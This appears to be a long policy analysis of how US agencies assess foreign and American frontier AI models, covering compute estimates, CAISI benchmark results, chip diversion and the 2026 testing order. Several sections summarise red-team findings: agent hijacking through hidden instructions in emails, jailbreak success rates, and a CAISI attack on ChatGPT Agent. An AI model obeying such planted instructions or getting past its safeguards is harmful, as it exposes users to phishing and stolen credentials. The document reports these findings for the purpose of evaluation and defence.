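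The most serious danger is that agencies will use the comparison to argue for more money. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave some of the highest estimates. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, the IC estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The forecasters may have been honest, since they knew little and feared the worst, but high estimates also helped them justify larger budgets.

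DOD is in a similar position with AI, because it would lead the comparison and could use an alarming result to ask Congress for more. Many people already make loose claims about the gap. The Cipher Brief wrote that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow", while the United States "has to pass a bill first". But American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude through a contractor in 2024 without a new law.

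ODNI's involvement should reduce the risk of exaggeration a little, since ODNI gains less than DOD from a bigger defence budget. It would help more if analysts gave ranges instead of a single ranking and wrote down what they expected to see in a year. Photographs of missile launchers eventually corrected the missile gap estimates, but they can't show whether foreign officers use chatbots, so an exaggerated estimate of AI adoption could last much longer.

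## How are foreign frontier AI projects assessed?

Officials can count users to see how widely a rival uses AI, but they also need to know how good the rival's own models are and how soon better ones will arrive. Much of this is public for Chinese companies, because several of the leading ones let anyone download their models, and CAISI has published five rounds of tests of those models. In 2026, most estimates put the best of these models three to ten months behind the best American ones. Secret intelligence matters most for what isn't public, such as unreleased models, the chips a company actually has, and its plans.

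### The order to collect

The Action Plan limits this task to "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". The White House gave the DNI a much wider task in section 4(e) of NSPM-11.

The new task covers the whole "AI technology stack", which the memorandum defines as hardware and cloud services, data pipelines and labelling, models, the security measures that protect them, and applications. It also covers foreign AI governance. An officer who used to follow one Chinese chatbot might now also follow the firm that labels its training data, the cloud service that runs it, and a draft rule in Beijing about who may use the chatbot. The definition omits electricity and researchers, though a shortage of either can delay a project.

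Agencies decide which items on this long list to collect on first by using the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a classified ranking that the DNI maintains. It pairs topics with countries and groups and gives each pair a priority. Managers consult the ranking when two requests compete for the same satellite or the same few linguists. Chinese AI chips would presumably rank high and Brazilian AI regulation low. A talented laboratory in a low-ranked country may therefore get almost no attention until it does something surprising. Outsiders can't see where foreign AI ranks, so they can't tell whether NSPM-11 raised its priority.

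NSPM-11 also covers foreign AI that threatens "economic security, and strategic competitiveness", but it doesn't mention the limit on commercial spying in Biden's 2022 executive order on signals intelligence. That order barred agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American firms a competitive advantage. Under it, an agency could tell the president that a Chinese laboratory had found a cheaper way to train models, but couldn't collect the method to give it to an American competitor.

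### What an assessor can observe

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | How much computing power a company could have | Misses smuggled and rented chips |
| Data-centre construction | Location and rough size | Seldom reveals the tenant or the chips inside |
| Power use | How much hardware is running | Training a model and serving customers can look alike |
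| Hiring | New projects, sometimes months ahead | Adverts may be out of date or meant to impress investors |
| Research papers | Methods, and sometimes the size of a training run | Companies choose what to publish |
| Released models | Actual abilities, through direct tests | Available only once the work is finished |
| Company statements | Plans and claimed scores | Companies have reasons to exaggerate and to conceal |
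| Secret collection | Unreleased models, real chip supplies, intentions | Few sources, possible deception, few cleared readers |

The most reliable evidence about a foreign AI project tends to come last. Analysts may see a new data centre a year before anyone trains a model in it, but they can learn little from it about how good the model will be. They can test a model thoroughly once they have downloaded it, but by then the foreign company is already working on the next one.

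Company statements need particular care because the same company may overstate some things and understate others. A developer that wants customers will make its model look as strong as possible. If it got its chips illegally, it will also want people to believe it used very few. Both biases make the company look more efficient.

A good secret source can report things that aren't publicly known, such as a failed training run. A failed run uses as much electricity as a successful one, so an analyst with only satellite images might expect a powerful new model that never appears.

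### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. When the developer has published enough about the model, a common rule of thumb gives the answer:

*training compute ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens of training data*

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is there because the computer does about two operations per weight to process each token and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

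Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion weights but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. Alibaba said it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 22 billion and by 36 trillion gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists the same figure and labels its confidence in it "likely". Mistakenly using all 235 billion weights would make the estimate more than ten times too high. Anyone can check the number of weights in the downloaded file, but must rely on Alibaba's statement for the number of tokens.

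If the developer publishes nothing, the analyst has to start from the hardware. Suppose the invented company with the cooling units, from the earlier example, has chips that can each do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Input | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply for the chips and their cooling | 20 megawatts | 40 megawatts |
| Power needed per chip | 1.8 kilowatts | 1.2 kilowatts |
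| Number of chips | 11,100 | 33,300 |
| Share of top speed reached in practice | 25% | 45% |
| Length of the training run | 60 days | 120 days |
| Training compute | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is about 11 times the low one, although none of the four inputs is uncertain by more than a factor of two. The errors would probably not all point the same way, and if they are independent, the likely range narrows to a factor of about 3.4. An intercepted invoice that gave the exact number of chips would remove the first two rows and cut the worst case from a factor of 11 to 3.6. The estimate would still be wrong if the company used the chips for something else.

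Even a perfect estimate of a model's training compute would be a poor guide to what it can do. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 took less than a fifth of that but scored 142 on Epoch AI's index of overall ability, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. Training methods had improved in the two years between them, so an assessor who ranked models by compute alone would have underestimated R1.

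Comparing models of similar age helps only somewhat. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2 Thinking three months after GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that it used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's compute and scored 146 to GPT-5's 150. The compute estimate for GPT-5 is only "speculative", so the comparison is weak evidence that Chinese companies are 16 times as efficient. Epoch AI's data include no compute figure for several newer Chinese models, including GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

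### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Testing a released model avoids most of this guesswork. CAISI downloads the weights and runs the model on rented American hardware, so the Chinese developer can't see the test questions or swap in a different version.

| Date | Chinese models | Main American comparison | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every test |
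| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
| 8 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 | Level with a model released six months earlier |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Leading American cyber models | Well behind in cyber attacks |

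(The Opus and Mythos models are Anthropic's, and the GPT models are OpenAI's.)

The first evaluation was a direct response to the Action Plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. His claim held for some skills but not others. In scores that CAISI published in December 2025, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of the tasks on a hacking test called Cybench, and DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, GPT-5 scored 89.8 and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89.0. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on one set of competition mathematics problems.

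The same pattern shows up in 2026. These scores come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% (estimated) | 39% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs in real software) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
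| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97% | 99% | 100% |

The mathematics test has become too easy to distinguish between the models. The American model is far ahead on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private, so developers couldn't have trained their models on the answers. The gap is just as wide on the hacking challenges, which are public, so PortBench's privacy can't fully explain the American model's lead.

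### How test scores become months

CAISI combined the results of these different tests using item response theory, a method from school examinations, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability score θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty score δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. CAISI chose the scores that best fit all the results, so it can compare models on one scale even if they were given different tests.

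On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI then plotted the best American and Chinese scores by release date. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In DeepSeek's own results, it had matched American models about two months older. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which results to report, while CAISI committed to its set of tests before seeing how V4 Pro did on them.

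Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, were not convinced by CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro. They pointed out that three tests account for much of the difference: PortBench, a set of hacking challenges, and a test of abstract reasoning. CAISI ran only some of the hacking tasks on V4 Pro and estimated the rest. On the abstract reasoning test, V4 Pro scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields, so a bad result in a field with only one test counts heavily.

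Their other objection was that CAISI runs models in a plain set-up with a fixed budget, whereas developers train them to work with more elaborate coding tools. This is a fair criticism of the absolute scores. It applies less to the gap between American and Chinese models, because both used the plain set-up and nobody knows which would gain more from better tools. Brand and Lambert disagree with each other about how close the Chinese models are.

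Companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly, which makes the models look weaker than they are in many other comparisons. To avoid this, CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself and first checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores. It also tested the American models with some of their outer safeguards switched off, so that refusing a hacking task would not be mistaken for being unable to do it.

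### Cyber attacks

CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 together and published the results a week after its release. The main test, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. A model gets a flawed version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the leading American models achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none.

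The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It could probably get through a small, badly protected network if someone gave it initial access. But the simulated network had no defenders and a deliberate way in, so the result doesn't mean that the model could break into a well-run bank.

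Two problems make the result less certain than it looks. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint one, presumably because the set-up had changed. Neither problem is big enough to explain the 44-point gap.

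The kind of test used can also greatly change how capable a model appears. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at finding software flaws. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 percent and GLM-5.2 at 21 percent. Both results can be right, because finding a flaw and turning it into a working attack are separate skills. An intelligence summary would therefore mislead its readers if it called the two models "equal at hacking" or described GLM-5.2 as harmless.

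### Security, censorship and cost

CAISI also tests how safe Chinese models are for their users. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read, such as an email. NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 were 12 times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on American models. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. The same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

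GLM-5.2 did much better than DeepSeek had in 2025. None of CAISI's 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, though attacks tailored to each model worked on it sooner than on closed American models. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build working exploits without stating a bad purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. Anyone who downloads the weights can also remove the refusals. GLM-5.2's better results show that the 2025 DeepSeek findings were a bad basis for generalising about the security of Chinese models only nine months later.

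Censorship results depend on the language. CAISI measures how often a model's answers match Chinese Communist Party talking points. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the rate was about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, says CAISI found that this alignment deepened with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI's published reports don't support this. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English, and its reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no censorship scores, even though the Action Plan recommended such tests.

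The finding on cost reversed within eight months. In September 2025 CAISI reported that an American model, GPT-5 mini according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), performed similarly to DeepSeek's best model and cost 35 percent less. By May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Cost affects how many people adopt a model, so officials still relying on the 2025 result would have underestimated V4 Pro's appeal abroad.

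### How far behind are Chinese models?

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall | 4 months on average |
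| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Best open models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Best open models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last four rows compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but the two comparisons are similar because the best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. *How far behind are open models?*, the source of the last two rows, repeated its analysis with Chinese models alone and got nearly the same result for the period since mid-2024.

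That analysis also best explains why the estimates differ. The gap is almost twice as wide on private tests as on public ones. Developers may have trained their models on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which would raise the scores of those that did so more. But OpenAI has had access to most of the problems in one "private" mathematics test, which may have made American models look further ahead than they are.

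Estimates also differ on whether the gap is growing. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has widened since. But UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag in cyber skills fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to 4 to 7 months in 2026. Both can be right if Chinese developers have concentrated on coding and hacking. These results support Lambert's argument in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities it covers.

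The most recent figures are for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It matched an American model within 93 days on one index but trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on another, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

All of these gaps are measured against past models. "Six months behind" means that today's best Chinese model matches an American model from six months ago, which doesn't imply that a Chinese company will match today's best American model six months from now. UK AISI made the same point about Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which showed unusually large jumps in cyber ability. The tests also miss models that a company or military laboratory has built but kept to itself, which only secret intelligence collection is likely to find.

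### Chip diversion

Chips are *diverted* when they end up with a user or in a country that the export rules don't allow. In a typical scheme, a front company orders servers for a customer in a permitted country, then somebody relabels the boxes and ships them on. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips. A Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. Prosecutors said workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that apparently did not exist.

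One such network could supply enough chips to train a serious model, even though the quantity is tiny next to Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips. Running at 35 percent of a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, roughly three times as many as it took to train Qwen3-235B. Not all of the chips reached China, and running them also takes a data centre and skilled staff.

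Intelligence can help enforcement officers decide where to look. Customs papers list the declared buyer, but an intercepted message might identify the real one, and satellite pictures might show that the declared buyer's "data centre" is an empty warehouse. The White House also recommends exploring chips that can verify their location. Prosecutors seldom reveal whether a case began with an intelligence tip, so the public record can't show how much the IC contributes.

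Chip rentals are harder to detect. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that Moonshot got access to advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand, according to Just Security. He also accused it of copying abilities from an Anthropic model. If a Chinese company rents chips in a Thai data centre over the internet, an inspector will find every chip where the paperwork says it should be. The rental may also be legal, depending on its terms. Detecting it requires finding out who the data centre's customers are, either through intelligence work or through rules that make cloud companies report them.

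In June 2026 Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, released what CAISI thought was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world, even though the Commerce Department had put the company on its list of firms that American exporters may not freely supply. Z.ai may have used smuggled or rented American chips, relied on Chinese ones, or trained so efficiently that it needed few of either. Each explanation calls for a different response. Better inspections would help against smuggling, for example, but not against a company that trains on Chinese chips. CAISI's tests can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure the finished model.

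### What the IC says, and past surprises

The IC's public statements on foreign AI are much vaguer than CAISI's. ODNI judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, and a year later it called China the most capable competitor in AI. Both statements are plausible, but neither gives the size of the gap, and the second would be true whether China was three months behind or three years. The classified versions may well be more precise. The public can check CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap against the next set of tests, but has no way to check whether the IC's forecasts were right.

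Some past intelligence surprises happened because collected information did not reach analysts in time. On 20 September 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb by mid-1953. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. An American aircraft had already collected traces of the test, but the news had apparently not reached the people writing the estimate.

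DeepSeek's R1 model shook technology markets in January 2025. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested it within a week, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models more than eight months after R1's release.

CAISI has since become faster, publishing its results on V4 Pro and Kimi K3 about a week after each release. Faster testing also helps correct false alarms. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the Chinese lag might shrink to "weeks". Three days after the article appeared, the joint British and American tests showed that this was wrong, at least for cyber attacks.

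But tests run after a model's release come too late to serve as a warning. Network defenders need that warning most, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once others have copied it. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave them four days' notice before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In August 2026 they got two weeks' notice from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's announcement that its new GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights while it strengthened its safeguards.

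## How do security agencies test and protect American frontier models?

CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model only after its release, but American developers can hand over a model weeks before release, often with its safeguards switched off. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of this kind, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

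Developers took part in testing voluntarily, and a civilian office was in charge. In June 2026, however, Trump gave the NSA the main role in judging models' hacking abilities, and the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market.

### Who tests what

In NSM-25, Biden divided the work by subject and by secrecy.

| Office | Task under NSM-25 | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute in Commerce (later CAISI) | Voluntary, unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for autonomous behaviour | Tests of at least two unreleased models by 22 April 2025 |
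| NSA's AI Security Center | Classified tests of how much a misused model could speed up cyberattacks | Able to test by 21 February 2025 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration in the Energy Department | Nuclear and radiological tests, classified and unclassified | Able to test by 21 February 2025, first results by 22 April |
| Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | A roadmap for classified biological and chemical tests | 22 May 2025 |

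The other agencies had to send their results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The institute was the main channel for warning developers about dangerous models, so a company had one office to deal with instead of four.

The institute set up the interagency Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to coordinate the testing. Its first members were experts from the Defense Department, the NSA, Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* described the taskforce as putting NSM-25 into practice. The taskforce continued after the change of president and had members from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. Trump rescinded NSM-25 a month later, and it is unclear whether the taskforce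 has kept its role.

The Action Plan put CAISI in charge of national security testing in general, with support from weapons and cyber experts at other agencies. This formally conflicted with NSM-25, which was still in force and left nuclear risk to the Energy Department, but CAISI needed the other agencies' experts anyway. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow evaluators from across government to take part and tests to be run in classified facilities.

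CAISI's leadership and name have both changed. Chris Fall, its director when it signed those agreements, had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom officials reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence," which some experts call more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, 2026). The office remains industry's main point of contact for testing.

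### Why some tests are secret

To test whether a model can solve a nuclear weapons design problem, a tester has to know the right answer. Even the question can reveal sensitive information, because it shows which step a bomb-maker would find difficult. The Atomic Energy Act classifies this kind of information from the moment someone produces it.

Cyber tests can be secret for other reasons. A realistic test might use software flaws that nobody has fixed, or copy the layout of a real military network. The scores can be sensitive too, because a foreign spy agency could use them to identify the model that is best at breaking into power companies and try to steal it. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of training data.

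Moving the model is often the hard part of testing because the company doesn't want its weights to leave its own computers, and the government can't send its questions there. In NSM-25, Biden asked the Energy Department for technical and legal tools to bring companies' models into its secure facilities quickly. The National Nuclear Security Administration had begun testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret setting in April 2024, six months before Biden signed the memorandum.

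The nuclear agency and Anthropic later found a way to use the agency's secret knowledge without disclosing it. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a level of detail it could share, which Anthropic used to train a *classifier*, a small program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier was right about 96 percent of the time in early tests. Those tests used invented conversations, so real users may fool it more often. Still, this method gives the developer a tool it can use, whereas from a classified score alone it would learn only that it has a problem.

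### One evaluation from access to repair

The best public account of a full evaluation is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), which covers ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The evaluation was one of the collaborations with American developers that, according to NIST, Trump had asked CAISI to pursue through the Action Plan.

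OpenAI gave CAISI's engineers early access to its AI agent so that they could learn how it worked. After the agent was released in July 2025, the engineers attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. The flaws looked useless at first because of other layers of protection, but the engineers then combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

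CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day.

This case was easy in some ways because nothing in it was classified, the developer wanted to know about the flaws, and a software repair fixed them. A finding that a model is very good at designing pathogens would be harder to act on, because the ability is spread through the weights and the developer can only retrain the model, add safeguards or delay its release. Early access alone also didn't uncover the flaws. The engineers needed time with the finished product, which suggests that a short test before release will miss some problems.

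### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Section 3 of Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers testing. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary scheme for developers.

| Party | What the order asks |
|---|---|
| NSA | Build the benchmark together with the Treasury and CISA. The NSA's director then determines what counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others |
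| DNI | Nothing. The order does not name the DNI |
| CAISI | Nothing by name. The lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent |
| Developers | They may ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next |

The 30 days end when the developer shares the model with those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Klare correctly describes the review as coming before public release, but it could happen earlier than that suggests. If a developer gave its partners a month with the model, the government could have it two months before the public did.

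The order covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that posed no hacking threat but could help someone make a nerve agent. For such risks, developers still rely on their agreements with CAISI and the Energy Department.

In the same section, Trump also ruled out using the scheme to create any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the labeling is not voluntary, and a developer can refuse only the next step, giving access. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark the developer "can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The NSA shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model qualified.

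The label carries no legal penalty. Its importance depends on what the government does to companies that have it, and events that month made developers take it seriously.

### What happened after the order

On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. He supported the NSA's role but argued that public findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, so the pause had either ended by then or did not apply to Chinese models.

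Three days after the Journal's report, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week. Anthropic presumably had to cut off Americans too because it could not check every user's nationality.

According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Amazon apparently triggered the ban by reporting a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. The NSA's new benchmark was not the cause. The ban's legal basis was doubtful. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called this a strained basis for the ban, partly because Commerce's export bureau has held that potential access alone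 does not count as releasing technology. Commerce could have tried to add the models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 during the dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions that caused this.

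On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The 12-day delay was well under the 30 days the order allows, although the order's scheme did not formally exist yet. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the White House was meanwhile pressing Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google already did.

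Think tanks on the right and left both concluded from these cases that the government was in effect licensing AI models. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the government's steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. They are largely right about June and July. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market.

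Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). The large developers had seen it, but open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, and a coalition of groups from left and right asked for publication (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). There is a good case for hiding the test questions, but a much weaker one for hiding the rules about deadlines, confidentiality and appeals, since knowing them wouldn't help anyone cheat.

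One rule did become public: the White House told developers that the scheme would not include open-weight models. On the same day, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was urging the world to use American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The exemption spares small developers some trouble, but it leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards.

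### What American agencies are known to have tested

| Agency | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026; access to Mythos Preview in April | Which unreleased models it tested, and most of the results |
| NSA | Experimental use of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks | Whether any model has gone through the classified benchmark |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Tests of Claude in a top-secret setting from 2024 | The scores |
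| CISA | No access to Mythos Preview in late April 2026 | What it has received since |

The facts about access in April come from Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Leaving out CISA was odd because it helps protect civilian networks, such as those of hospitals and water companies, which were the likely targets if attackers obtained a similar model.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but he did not say which companies had agreed or whether any had shared an unreleased model. "Access" might mean a test before release, an ordinary subscription, or a copy on the agency's own computers.

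The NSA has an interest in the outcome of its tests because it decides whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool and is also a prospective user of such tools. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was also evaluating how well Mythos finds weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, Defense One reported. The NSA's advantage as a tester is that it knows better than Commerce what a serious attack requires. But when a model finds a flaw, the agency again has to choose between reporting it and using it to spy. The June order has other officials advise the NSA's director but does not settle that choice.

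### How good the models are at hacking

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. The company said the model's hacking skills made a general release too risky. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

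In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the same attack later used to test Kimi K3. It completed all the steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps.

By December the institute needed a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network, without human help, in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened this network and, unlike in the earlier test, had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, far less than a professional would charge for a day of the same work.

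Some of the conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that an ordinary customer would have to get past, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute still concluded that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities. Over eight months, the best result had improved from occasional success against an easy target to consistent success against a hard one.

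One of Conner's questions about the secret framework was whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. It evidently did not stop the British test that produced these numbers, but both models were already on the market by the time the institute published, and the rules for unreleased models may be stricter.

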